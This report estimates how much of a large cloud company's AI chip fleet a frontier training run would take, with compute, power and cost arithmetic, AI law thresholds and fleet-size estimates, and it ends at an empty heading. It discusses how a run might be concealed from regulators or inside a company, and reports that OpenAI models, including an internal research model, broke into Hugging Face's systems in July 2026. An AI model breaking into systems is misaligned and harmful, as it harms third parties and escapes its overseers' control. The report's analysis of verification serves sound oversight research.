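# What share of a large cloud company's AI chips a frontier training run takes, and whether the run would show

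## What the share measures and why it matters

Developers train the most capable AI models on thousands to hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, all working on one job for weeks or months. If a company owns 40,000 such chips and a run needs all of them, it has none left for other work, and people inside and outside the company would notice. Google owns the equivalent of millions, so the same run might take about one per cent of its chips. Several laws attach duties to training runs above a certain size, partly on the theory that a large run is hard to hide. Whether that theory holds for the biggest owners of chips depends on what fraction of their chips a run takes, and on whether a fraction that small would show up in anyone's records.

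### The units

A training run feeds a model large amounts of data and adjusts its parameters, the numerical values that determine what it produces. Inference is the use of the finished model, for example to generate a chatbot's reply. The same chips can do both, so a data centre full of them could be doing either. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research institute RAND on how states could check one another's compliance, describes going from locating a data centre to determining its use as a large leap.

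The size of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations it takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations, meaning sums and multiplications on numbers with a fractional part), whereas FLOP per second measures a chip's speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100, which executes about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at its peak speed of 312 trillion operations per second. At that rate, one A100 would need roughly ten thousand years to reach 10^26 FLOP. In practice it would need longer, because real runs do not keep their chips at peak speed.

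Chips built for AI work are called accelerators, or AI chips. Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) are the best known, but Google designs its own, the TPU, and Amazon has Trainium. The few companies with the largest data centre fleets are called hyperscalers, and the four that matter here are Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta. Their fleets mix chips of very different speeds, which makes a plain count nearly meaningless, so analysts convert the counts into H100-equivalents (H100e). They divide a chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers, a low-precision format that is good enough for much AI work, by the same figure for Nvidia's H100. A chip twice as fast as an H100 counts as two H100e. The conversion is rough because it leaves out memory and the links between chips, which both matter a lot for training.

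A chip-hour is one H100-equivalent working for one hour. Oversight proposals already use similar units. For example, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that AI companies log all their workloads in GPU-hours and label each one as research, inference or something else.

### Three sizes of run

The smallest run considered here is 10^25 FLOP, a figure from the European Union's AI Act. Under Article 51(2), a general-purpose model that took more than this to train is presumed to pose "systemic risk". Its provider must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Commission has also had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect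 AI models, block market access*). Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act may also cover models that a company never releases.

The middle size, 10^26 FLOP, is the threshold in California's SB 53, enacted on 29 September 2025. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model by the compute of the original training run plus any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and receives scores. A developer meets the definition when it starts a run intended to reach that size, well before it has a product to examine. The law is in force, and California is still working out how to apply it. New York and Illinois have also enacted frontier-AI laws, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

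The 10^26 figure is older than SB 53. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, required companies to notify the US government about models above the same threshold, but the Trump administration revoked it. California's threshold may change too, because the state's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update the definition. The department must consider, among other criteria, whether parties other than the developer can verify who falls under the definition.

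The largest size, 10^27 FLOP, is ten times the California threshold, and none of these laws uses it. It represents today's biggest training runs. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, associated roughly that amount with leading frontier models.

People disagree about where to set the training-compute threshold. Most of the Claude models the AI company Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that set new performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, concludes that a 10^26 threshold on its own can miss capable models. Anthropic has recommended 10^25 for large developers since June 2026, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*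 (2026), from the Chinese news portal 凤凰网. Sacks objects that such a low threshold could burden smaller developers and give the richest laboratories an advantage.

The dispute matters for visibility because, for a given duration and type of chip, a run of 10^25 FLOP occupies a tenth of the chips that a run of 10^26 does. A lower threshold brings more of the capable models under the law, but the runs it adds are harder to see. A pseudonymous forum post, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), takes Anthropic's disclosure as bad news for any international agreement that relies on monitoring compute. That conclusion may be premature because, as a reply to the post pointed out, "most" Claude models leaves room for the largest ones to exceed 10^26.

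The total also depends on which stages of training are counted. Heim and Koessler recommended in 2024 that regulators count only pre-training, the long first stage on bulk data, because fine-tuning usually added around 1% to it. SB 53 also counts the later stages, and a recital of the AI Act includes the generation of synthetic training data as well. The broader count now fits practice better. According to Epoch AI, pre-training made up 90–99% of training compute when the EU drafted its law, but developers now rely heavily on later stages that can use significant compute. Generating synthetic data is itself inference, since a model writes text on which another model then trains. Whether chip-hours count as training or inference therefore depends partly on legal definitions, and two people could reasonably compute different shares for the same model.

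### Why the rules need large runs to be visible

Regulators chose training compute mostly because it is practical. A developer can estimate it before training starts, and an outside party such as a cloud provider can check it without learning the developer's secrets. Heim and Koessler concede that it is an imperfect proxy for risk and recommend it only as a first filter for models that deserve closer study.

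That outside check is the weak point, because a developer knows the size of its own run, while an authority has to hear of it or find out. The EU's system starts with a notification from the provider, and California's with documents that the developer publishes. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes California's approach as relying on companies to manage their risks and disclose the evidence, and empowering government bodies to verify what they claim. But this kind of verification begins with a company's claim, so if the company declares nothing, an authority can act only if something else has revealed the run.

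A company's released products are a poor guide to what it has trained. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Andrš cites OpenAI's technical report, in which a research model that existed only inside the company had the broadest confirmed role in the break-in. McCandlish cites the same incident against California's 10^26 threshold, arguing that a rule based on that number alone left the incident outside regulation.

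Baker and colleagues write that a full check would require an inspector to confirm that declared uses of AI chips are what their owners claim, and that there are no undeclared uses in either known or hidden data centres. A run inside a hyperscaler's fleet would take place in a known data centre, so nobody would have to hide a building, and satellite images of the site would not show whether the run was happening.

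Their paper covers "large-scale" computing, which they define as thousands of high-end chips working for several months, and they leave smaller uses aside partly because methods built on sampling and approximation may fail to tell a small violation from statistical noise. The definition is an absolute one, whereas noise grows with the thing measured. In a fleet of millions, a run on several thousand chips is large by the definition and could still be smaller than the error in an inspector's total. (How small that error would have to be is a question about audits, and a later section takes it up.)

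### Hiding a run from outsiders, and hiding one from the company

Some hyperscalers both train their own models and rent chips to others, so a training run could go unnoticed in two ways. The company could train a model and hide the run from regulators, investors and foreign governments, or a customer could train one on rented chips without the company knowing what the job is. In either case, regulators who watched only the best-known laboratories would miss a lot of hardware. Epoch AI estimates that the leading developers, including Anthropic, xAI and the laboratories inside Google and Meta, together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute.

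A job that uses forty thousand of a company's four million chips takes one per cent of them whether it belongs to the company or to a tenant, but the records differ in the two cases.

When the company itself is hiding the run, the best evidence is internal, such as the logs that match jobs to chips, the plans that reserve capacity and what the staff remember. Outsiders have to rely on information that leaves the company, such as its published accounts and its chip orders. Those figures cover the whole fleet, so outsiders could detect a run that uses one per cent of the chips only if it noticeably changed the totals.

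When a customer rents the chips, the cloud company has the contract and the bill, so it knows how many chip-hours the customer bought, but it may not know what the chips computed. Baker and colleagues discuss Confidential Computing, a hardware feature more commonly used to let customers run programs on a cloud provider's machines without exposing those programs to the provider. The size of the run may also matter more here than its share of the company's chips. A customer who rents 40,000 chips for three months is probably a major account at any cloud company, however large its fleet.

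The distinction also matters when an inspector finds an undeclared run and has to decide whether the provider was complicit. Baker and colleagues suggest settling this by requiring providers to report violations. They argue that a provider can reasonably be expected to detect a violation on its own machines before an international inspector does, so failing to report it would be a sign of complicity. This is fair only if a job of that size would stand out to an attentive provider.

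### Fleet share and annual share

The fleet share is a plain fraction, with both quantities in H100-equivalents:

fleet share = chips the run occupies ÷ chips in operation across the company's fleet

The denominator leaves out chips the company has bought but not yet put to work. A run on 40,000 H100e in a fleet of 4 million, a round number of the right order of magnitude for a hyperscaler, has a fleet share of 1% for as long as it lasts. The annual share is the run's chip-hours divided by all the chip-hours the fleet provides in a year, so if the run lasts three months, its annual share is 0.25%.

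A company can finish a run sooner by using more chips. If twice as many chips work just as efficiently, the run takes half as long, so the fleet share doubles and the annual share stays about the same. The fleet share is therefore the one to compare with records of a given week, such as a schedule of which chips are free, and the annual share is the one to compare with yearly totals.

Neither figure is the probability that a run would be discovered, because a run also needs people, who may reveal it. Baker and colleagues list whistleblower programmes and staff interviews among the ways to detect a run, and say that how well these work depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they remain. A run on 40,000 chips needs much the same team at Google as at a company with no other chips.

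## Converting a training run into chips, days and megawatts

Manufacturers publish the peak speed of their chips, so turning a training run into a number of chips takes one division:

chips = FLOP ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × seconds)

The H100's peak is 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Utilisation is the share of that peak that a run turns into useful arithmetic. It stays well below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for numbers to arrive from memory or from other chips. At 40% utilisation, one H100 performs about 396 trillion operations per second. Ninety days contain 7.776 million seconds, so the chip performs about 3.08 × 10^21 operations in that time. A run of 10^26 FLOP therefore needs about 32,500 H100s for ninety days, a run of 10^25 needs 3,250, and a run of 10^27 needs 325,000.

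The same equation gives a run's duration if the number of chips is known, or its total compute if both are known. With 100,000 H100s at 40% utilisation, a developer reaches 10^26 FLOP in about 29 days and 10^27 in about 293 days. The 40,000 chips in the earlier example would reach about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, just over California's threshold.

### How far the assumptions move the answer

Ninety days, 40% and 16-bit arithmetic are all choices, and a company in a hurry would choose differently from one with chips to spare. The table changes one assumption at a time, then shows the two most extreme combinations.

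| Assumptions | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days, 40% utilisation, 16-bit | 3,250 | 32,500 | 325,000 |
| 30 days | 9,750 | 97,500 | 975,000 |
| 180 days | 1,625 | 16,250 | 162,500 |
| 30% utilisation | 4,330 | 43,300 | 433,000 |
| 50% utilisation | 2,600 | 26,000 | 260,000 |
| 8-bit, at twice the 16-bit speed | 1,625 | 16,250 | 162,500 |
| 30 days, 30%, 16-bit | 13,000 | 130,000 | 1,300,000 |
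| 180 days, 50%, 8-bit | 650 | 6,500 | 65,000 |

The assumed duration of ninety days affects the answer most, and it is also the assumption that a developer can change most freely. A company that wanted to use a small share of its chips could train for longer, but it would finish later, with methods that had aged in the meantime. Epoch AI found that the training time of the largest runs since 2018 had been growing by a factor of about 1.5 a year, alongside growth in the number of chips and their speed.

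The table uses a narrower range of utilisation than some published estimates. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes 15% to 35% for pre-training, based on Nvidia's H800, which has the same peak speed as the H100 but worse memory and slower links between chips. At 15%, a run of 10^26 FLOP would need about 87,000 chips for ninety days. So 40% is reasonable for a well-run job on good hardware, but it is somewhat optimistic, and an estimate that uses it will tend to understate the number of chips needed.

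The third choice is the number format. Chips do arithmetic faster on numbers with fewer digits, and an H100 is up to twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. The full doubling is hard to get because developers usually keep some steps of the training at higher precision, and because memory doesn't speed up with the arithmetic, so chips spend more of their time waiting for data and utilisation falls. Denain and Wu use a peak of 1,513 trillion operations per second for 8-bit training on the H800, only about 1.5 times the 16-bit figure. A threshold of 10^26 operations counts 8-bit and 16-bit operations equally, although an 8-bit operation takes less of a chip's time.

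A 10^26 run takes 6,500 chips in the bottom row and 130,000 in the row above it, a factor of twenty. Neither figure is likely, because each combines assumptions that all push the chip count in the same direction. Duration alone accounts for a factor of six, so anyone who quotes a single chip count for a run of known size should also give the duration.

### Using an 8-bit unit for a 16-bit run

The worked example uses the H100's 16-bit speed, whereas analysts count fleets in H100-equivalents (H100e), which compare chips by their 8-bit speed. This difference mostly cancels out. A chip that is twice as fast as an H100 on 8-bit numbers counts as two H100e. If switching to 16-bit halves its speed, as it does the H100's, the chip is still twice as fast as an H100. A 16-bit run that needs 32,500 H100s will therefore need 32,500 H100e of any chip that slows down by the same factor.

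Nvidia's Rubin chips are an exception. In a forum reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov puts their 8-bit speed at 4.4 times their 16-bit speed, compared with the usual factor of two on older chips. A 16-bit run on Rubin chips would therefore occupy about 2.2 times as many H100e as the formula suggests, or about 71,500 for 10^26 FLOP. This may not come up often, because developers with Rubin chips have a strong reason to train in 8-bit. But as the chips spread, a fleet's H100e total will increasingly overstate its 16-bit capacity, and a 16-bit run's share of the fleet will look too small.

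### Power

OpenAI is the only leading developer that has published its computing capacity over time as electrical power. It had about 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives a median estimate of 1.743 million H100e for that capacity, or about 1.1 kilowatts per H100e. At that rate, the ninety-day runs of 10^25, 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP draw roughly 3.5, 35 and 350 megawatts. Thirty-five megawatts would power about 28,000 average American homes, based on Epoch AI's comparison with household use.

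The figure of 1.1 kilowatts per H100e is uncertain. Epoch AI's 90% interval for OpenAI's chips runs from 1.25 to 2.19 million H100e, so the power per H100e could be anywhere from about 0.9 to 1.5 kilowatts. Epoch AI also uses developers' power disclosures, where it has them, to estimate their chips, so the figure partly reflects its own assumptions about power per chip and isn't an independent measurement.

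The ratio of power to H100e also falls over time. Epoch AI's figures for OpenAI imply about 1.9 kilowatts per H100e at the end of 2023 and about 1.6 at the end of 2024, presumably because newer chips do more work per watt. Some large sites still have a ratio well above the latest average. Epoch AI estimates that the New Carlisle data centre, which Amazon runs for Anthropic, has the equivalent of roughly 700,000 H100s and about 1.1 gigawatts of capacity, or 1.6 kilowatts per H100e. A run of 10^26 FLOP there would draw about 50 megawatts instead of 35. It would occupy under 5% of the site's chips, and a run of 10^27 would occupy nearly half of them.

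### Rental cost

Chip-hours are the useful measure for estimating cost and, unlike power, do not depend on how long the run takes. Every 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 million chip-hours at 40% utilisation in 16-bit.

A run's estimated cost depends on which price per chip-hour is used. Denain and Wu assumed $1.50 to $3.00 for runs in 2024 and 2025, when $2 was a fair round number, but $2 is now too low. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) puts the implied rental price of an H100 at $2.95 an hour in the week to 28 November 2026. Different measures also give widely different prices. For mid-October, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives $2.74 for actual transactions with specialised cloud companies and a median advertised rate of $3.53 in a sample of 36 listings.

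| Run (90 days, 40%, 16-bit) | Chip-hours | Power | Rental at $2 | Rental at $2.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 7 million | 3.5 MW | $14 million | $21 million |
| 10^26 FLOP | 70 million | 35 MW | $140 million | $207 million |
| 10^27 FLOP | 702 million | 350 MW | $1.4 billion | $2.1 billion |

These prices are for H100s, and newer chips can cost more for the same work. In the same November week, Nvidia's B200 rented for $9.52 an hour, more than three times the H100's price, but it is only somewhat more than twice as fast. A hyperscaler that trains on its own chips gives up the income from renting them out instead of paying rent itself, and its accounts don't record that lost income as a cost of the run.

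Josh You estimates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. At the November price, a run of 10^26 FLOP that lasted one quarter would cost about 2% of that, and a run of 10^27 FLOP would cost about a fifth.

### How large real runs are

The largest known training run in Epoch AI's list is that of Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in 2025. Epoch AI estimates the run at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. With the standard assumptions, such a run takes about 163,000 H100e for ninety days and draws about 180 megawatts. Epoch AI's median estimate is that xAI was using 615,000 H100e in total at the end of 2025, so the run would have needed more than a quarter of that. xAI would almost certainly have noticed a job of this size, and would have had to rearrange a great deal to run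 it alongside its other work.

Developers rarely publish how much compute a model took, so outsiders have to infer it. Anthropic's disclosure of December 2026 suggests that they often overestimate it. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, its chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), was responding to OpenAI's proposal that laboratories agree limits on pre-training loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before the later stages of training. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Sam McCandlish added that most of the year's Claude models stayed under 10^26 FLOP, many of them far under, and that people tend to overestimate the compute behind Anthropic's models.

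Nesov, for example, had guessed that the Opus 4 series, one of Anthropic's larger lines of models, took 3 × 10^26 FLOP in 8-bit on about 50,000 H100s. After the disclosure he revised this to about 25,000 H100s' worth of compute in 16-bit. With the standard assumptions, that many chips would perform about 7.7 × 10^25 operations in ninety days, which fits under Anthropic's ceiling. His estimate of the hardware fell by a factor of two, while his estimate of the FLOP fell by about four because it also depends on the number format, which Anthropic did not specify.

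Anthropic's low figure apparently includes post-training and reinforcement learning as well as pre-training. McCandlish clarified this on X, according to backslashN.

The word "most" leaves more room for a large run because it counts every model equally. A year with many small releases could satisfy the statement however much compute the flagship took. Nesov thinks Anthropic's most capable models, Mythos and Fable, may be above the line. He uses a figure of 3 × 10^26 FLOP for Fable 5, which would take nearly 100,000 H100e ninety days. That figure is a guess from prices and loss curves, and his record on Opus is a reason to treat it with caution.

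The statement also covers only released models. 凤凰网 describes three unreleased ones in Kaplan's charts, from August, September and November 2026. The November model scores 186.3 on Anthropic's internal capability index, against 179.4 for Fable 5.2, the strongest model the company has released. Anthropic has not said what any of the three took to train. It has also postponed pre-training its next frontier model by at least six weeks. Nesov guesses that this run will take around 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP, which would need almost 490,000 H100e for ninety days, or half that number for 180 days.

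Of the rows in the table, 10^26 FLOP now looks like a sensible central estimate for a capable model, and 10^27 like the upper end of what a leading developer might attempt. The central estimate may not rise much. Kaplan expects that better algorithms could let a developer stay at the frontier in future without any single run exceeding 10^26 FLOP, even if it put no limit on the pace of its own research. He still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all use it. On that view, total demand for chips keeps growing, but individual runs, which the thresholds measure, need not grow.

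### What reinforcement learning changes

During reinforcement learning, the model writes out every attempt at a task in full, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. This can improve a model a lot without any change to its pre-training. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same pre-training loss, but they score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's index. GPT-4.5 has a clearly better pre-training loss than o3 but scores only 137. Radar Digital cautions that the companies' models were evaluated in different configurations, so small gaps between companies mean little, but the gaps here are large and between models from one company.

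All this writing is inference, which complicates the chips formula because it leaves much of a chip's arithmetic capacity unused. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of one) at a time. At each step the chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory again, and its arithmetic units sit idle while it does.

By a common rule of thumb, training on a token takes about six operations per parameter and generating one takes about two. Suppose the developer trains once on every token the model generates, and that training runs at 40% utilisation and generation at 5%. Generation then accounts for a quarter of the operations but nearly three quarters of the chip time, and utilisation for the whole stage is about 15%. Utilisation is even lower if the developer discards many of the attempts, as developers commonly do.

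Denain and Wu make a similar assumption. The main text of their analysis gives 5% to 20% for reinforcement learning, while the appendix describing the simulation gives 1% to 10%. The difference has little effect on their results, but it would greatly change an estimate for a model trained with a lot of reinforcement learning.

Suppose a run of 10^26 FLOP does half its operations in pre-training at 40% utilisation and half in reinforcement learning at 10%. Its average utilisation is 16%, because the reinforcement learning takes four times as long as the pre-training. The run needs about 81,000 H100e for ninety days, compared with 32,500 at 40% utilisation throughout, and at the November price it costs about $520 million instead of $207 million. Anthropic's figure includes reinforcement learning without giving its share, so training a Claude model with just under 10^26 FLOP could have taken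 either number of chips, or something in between.

This makes the run more visible in any record of chip-hours, because the same number of operations takes up more of the fleet for longer. But more of the run resembles a cloud company's ordinary business, because a chip generating practice answers does much the same work as one answering customers. The attempts are also largely independent, so a company can spread them over machines in several places, whereas pre-training generally needs its chips in constant, fast communication.

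Kaplan argues that if laboratories agreed to cap only pre-training, they would turn to smaller base models with much heavier reinforcement learning. He worries that this would be less safe, because intense optimisation against flawed scoring can make a model's misbehaviour worse. It would also make FLOP a poorer guide to how many chips a run needs, since more of the operations would take place at low and uncertain utilisation.

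### The final run and the rest of the project

The calculation so far covers only the final training run, which produces the finished model. Before that run, a developer also pays for smaller-scale experiments, synthetic data and models it never releases. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, and that only about $500 million of this went to the final runs of released models such as GPT-4.5.

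That was one company in one year. Denain and Wu could make their comparison because two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 and had to disclose what they spent on research compute. Denain and Wu estimated the FLOP behind each company's published models and converted that into dollars with the same formula as above, using a range of prices and utilisations. They matched each period of spending to the models released one quarter later, because companies spend the money before they release the model.

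| Company | Period | Research compute spending | Share on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | Q4 2024 – Q3 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | H2 2024 – H1 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

Final training runs account for a minority of spending at all three companies, even though OpenAI spent more than twenty times as much as either of the others. The differences between the companies' shares are much less certain. MiniMax's share is high largely because of one video model, Hailuo 02, whose estimated cost ranges from $5 million to $51 million. Excluding the Hailuo models lowers the share to 12.2%, but that figure is too low because the total still includes the research behind them. Z.ai's figure excludes any spending on research with its own hardware.

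Denain and Wu had reason to expect a higher share at companies behind the frontier, which can learn from the leaders what works and skip many experiments. MiniMax fits this expectation but Z.ai does not, and Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive.

They also warn that their shares measure spending, and that experiments probably do less computation per dollar than final runs, with more failed jobs and idle time. This matters much less for a fleet share than for a FLOP total, because nobody else can use a chip that sits idle between two experiments.

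If OpenAI's proportion held for a developer whose final runs came to 10^26 FLOP in a year, all its research together would take about 700 million chip-hours, or 80,000 H100e working all year. The proportion covers a company's research as a whole. OpenAI's $5 billion also paid for basic research that belongs to no particular model, so it doesn't follow that every model costs ten times as much as its final run.

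A hidden project could therefore be much larger than its final training run, or hardly larger at all. A company starting from nothing would also have to hide many months of experiments in its fleet. A hyperscaler with its own AI laboratory already runs such experiments openly and could use the results for a secret model, so it would have to lie only about the chips used in the final run.

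## Counting each company's chips

None of the four companies publishes how many AI chips it has, so outsiders have to estimate the denominator of the fleet share. The most detailed public estimate is Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, a dataset based mainly on the chip sellers' financial reports. Nvidia and Broadcom, which supply most of the chips, report their revenue every quarter. Epoch AI estimates how many chips that revenue represents and which companies bought them. It also relies heavily on analysts' public research, and warns that its figures are no substitute for the research those analysts sell.

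### From revenue to chips

To count Nvidia's chips, Epoch AI starts with the company's revenue from AI computing hardware, which was about $111 billion in the nine months to October 2025. Nvidia doesn't break this revenue down by chip, but its executives reveal enough on earnings calls to split it roughly between chip models. Epoch then divides each model's revenue by its average price to get the number sold.

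For example, Epoch AI estimated in the January 2026 run of its model that Nvidia sold about $23.3 billion of B300s, its most powerful chip at the time, in the third quarter of 2025. At $43,000 each, that is about 541,000 chips. A B300 is 2.53 times as fast as an H100 on 8-bit numbers, so these chips count as 1.37 million H100e, with a 90% interval of 1.16 to 1.61 million.

The prices are uncertain because Nvidia doesn't publish them and analysts disagree. The bank HSBC estimated about $36,000 per chip for the racks in which Nvidia sells most of its B200s, while the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated $44,000 to $49,000. Both figures include networking equipment, which Nvidia reports separately.

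Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has provided one check on the totals. He said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million chips of the H100's generation, Hopper, and 3 million of the next generation, Blackwell, excluding China. Epoch AI's model estimated 4.3 million Hopper chips and 2.54 million Blackwell chips. Since a Blackwell chip counts for about 2.5 H100e, Huang's numbers imply about 8% more computing power than the model does. That is reassuringly close, since Huang was probably rounding.

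Google's TPUs take more guesswork because Google buys them from Broadcom and there is no list price. Broadcom had about $20 billion of AI chip revenue in 2025. Roughly 65% of this came from custom accelerators, and Google probably accounted for around 90% of that portion, or about $12 billion. Epoch AI estimates the price of each TPU by adding Broadcom's profit margin to the cost of the silicon, memory and packaging. The seventh-generation TPU (TPUv7) costs about $5,000 to make, and Google pays about $12,000 for it.

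The estimate also depends on which TPU generation Broadcom was making each quarter. A TPUv7 counts as 2.3 H100e, while a TPU v5e, a cheap model from 2023, counts as about 0.2. In January 2026 Epoch AI revised its assumptions about Broadcom's margins and about when production switched between generations. The revision raised the estimated number of TPUs by only 5%, but their estimated computing power by 36%.

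Amazon designs its Trainium chips for its own data centres, so there is no comparable sales figure. Epoch AI first estimated that Amazon had about 2.5 million Trainium2 chips, based on the size of two large sites that Amazon built for Anthropic. In February 2026 Amazon said that just over 1.4 million had "landed", and Epoch AI adopted that number. The correction reduced Amazon's fleet by about 700,000 H100e, more than twice what a run of 10^27 FLOP occupies for ninety days.

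Epoch AI uses Monte Carlo models because nearly every input is uncertain. A computer draws a value for each input from its plausible range, calculates the total and repeats this many times. The median is the headline figure, and the 5th and 95th percentiles mark the ends of a 90% range. This range covers only the errors the modellers anticipated, and the Trainium2 correction is a reason to think the true uncertainty is somewhat wider.

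### Dividing the chips among buyers

Nvidia's total chip sales don't show who has the chips, partly because many go first to companies that assemble servers. Epoch AI starts from Nvidia's statements that its four or five largest customers account for about half of its data centre revenue, then divides that half using analysts' estimates. The research firm Omdia estimated that Microsoft bought 485,000 Nvidia AI chips in 2024, against 224,000 for Meta, 196,000 for Amazon and 169,000 for Google. Bloomberg's analysts found similar proportions. Averaging the two gives Microsoft about 21% of Nvidia's data centre revenue, Meta 11%, and Amazon and Google 8% each.

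These estimates stop around the beginning of 2025, and Nvidia shipped almost three times as much computing power in 2025 as in 2024, so most of the end-2025 count depends on extrapolating the companies' shares. Epoch AI checked these shares against the companies' capital expenditure. If Meta's share had stayed at 11%, Nvidia chips would have made up a shrinking part of Meta's capital spending even though AI was driving that spending up. Epoch AI therefore raised Meta to about 13%. It also raised Amazon and Google to about 9% to match Nvidia's statements about large cloud companies, and left Microsoft at 21%. A separate calculation from capital expenditure gave 18% for Microsoft and 11% for Meta, so any of these shares could be wrong by a few percentage points.

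Hyperscalers also get a little more for their money. If they account for a fraction h of sales and pay a fraction d less than other customers, then each dollar buys them more chips than the average dollar does, by a factor of:

(1 − h × d) ÷ (1 − d)

When h is one half and the discount is 5% to 10%, the factor is 1.03 to 1.06. Epoch AI raises the hyperscalers' chip counts accordingly.

For AMD, a smaller supplier, Epoch AI relies on Omdia's estimate that Meta bought about 50% of AMD's main AI chips in 2024 and Microsoft about 30%. It treats both figures as high-end estimates. It counts all Trainium chips as Amazon's and all TPUs made through 2025 as Google's, including any rented to customers.

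### The fleets at the end of 2025

By this method, Google owned 4.98 million H100e at the end of 2025 and Meta 2.31 million, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Secondary reports of the ownership dataset put Microsoft at about 3.4 million and Amazon at about 2.5 million.

| Company | Owned, end of 2025 (H100e) | 90% range | Main components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 4.98 million | 4.25–5.85 million | 3.73 million TPU, 1.23 million Nvidia |
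| Microsoft | about 3.4 million | perhaps 2.7–4.1 million | about 3.1 million Nvidia, 0.3 million AMD |
| Amazon | about 2.5 million | perhaps 2.0–3.0 million | about 1.2 million Nvidia, 0.9 million Trainium2 |
| Meta | 2.31 million | 1.87–2.84 million | 1.84 million Nvidia, 0.46 million AMD |

The ranges for Google and Meta come from Epoch AI. The ranges for Microsoft and Amazon use an assumed margin of a fifth either way, which makes them about as wide as the other two.

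Epoch AI's published inputs support the Microsoft figure well. Microsoft's share of Nvidia's sales was about 1.7 times Meta's over the period, which implies 3.1 million H100e of Nvidia chips. If Microsoft also kept buying three AMD chips for every five that Meta bought, it had almost 0.3 million H100e of AMD chips, for a total of 3.4 million.

Amazon's figure may be slightly high. Amazon's share of Nvidia's sales was about the same as Google's, so it probably had about 1.2 million H100e of Nvidia chips. A Trainium2 is about two thirds as fast as an H100, so 1.4 million of them add 0.9 million H100e. Amazon's older chips add at most 0.2 million, for a total of 2.2 to 2.4 million. Trainium3, which went on general sale in December 2025, could account for some of the difference between this total and Amazon's figure.

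The table's figures are also consistent with Epoch AI's estimate that the four companies and Oracle, another large cloud provider, together owned about 14.2 million H100e at the end of 2025, or 71% of the world's AI computing power. Subtracting the four fleets in the table leaves about a million for Oracle, which is plausible given its share of Nvidia's sales. This check uses the same dataset, so it isn't independent, but it would have exposed a large mistake in either of the secondary figures.

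The errors in the four figures are related. If Nvidia sold more chips than Epoch AI estimates, every fleet in the table is larger. So although the ranges for Microsoft and Meta overlap slightly, Meta is unlikely to have owned more chips than Microsoft.

### Bought but not yet running

Chips are counted as sold before a company can train on them. Nvidia books the revenue when it delivers to its immediate customer, often a server assembler, and the finished server may then wait for a building, power or cooling. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives a world total of about 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025. About 16 million of these were running if chips take three months to deploy, and about 12 million if they take six.

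Such a short delay makes a large difference because fleets are growing quickly. Epoch AI estimates that Google's fleet grew from 1.36 million H100e at the end of 2024 to 4.98 million a year later. At a steady growth rate, more than a quarter of the chips it owned at the end of 2025 would have arrived in the last three months.

Epoch AI assumes a lag of six weeks to six months and concludes that about 69% of Google's chips and 74% of Meta's were running at the end of 2025. That gives Google 3.42 million running H100e (2.62 to 4.55 million) and Meta 1.72 million (1.31 to 2.29 million). Similar percentages would give Microsoft about 2.4 million and Amazon about 1.8 million. Amazon's figure could be nearer 2 million, because its announcement about Trainium2 may already have referred to working chips.

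The evidence for the lag is thin and comes largely from CoreWeave, a cloud company that specialises in AI chips. CoreWeave reported that installation took about three months in early 2025 and was done "within weeks" by the end of the year. A single problem can also delay much of a chip generation, as when overheating racks reportedly held up many Blackwell installations for months in early 2025. Applying one average lag to every chip can also mislead. If some chips sit in storage for a year while others start work immediately, a uniform one-year delay would leave out every recent purchase that is already running, and these make up much of the running fleet.

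### The count in late 2026

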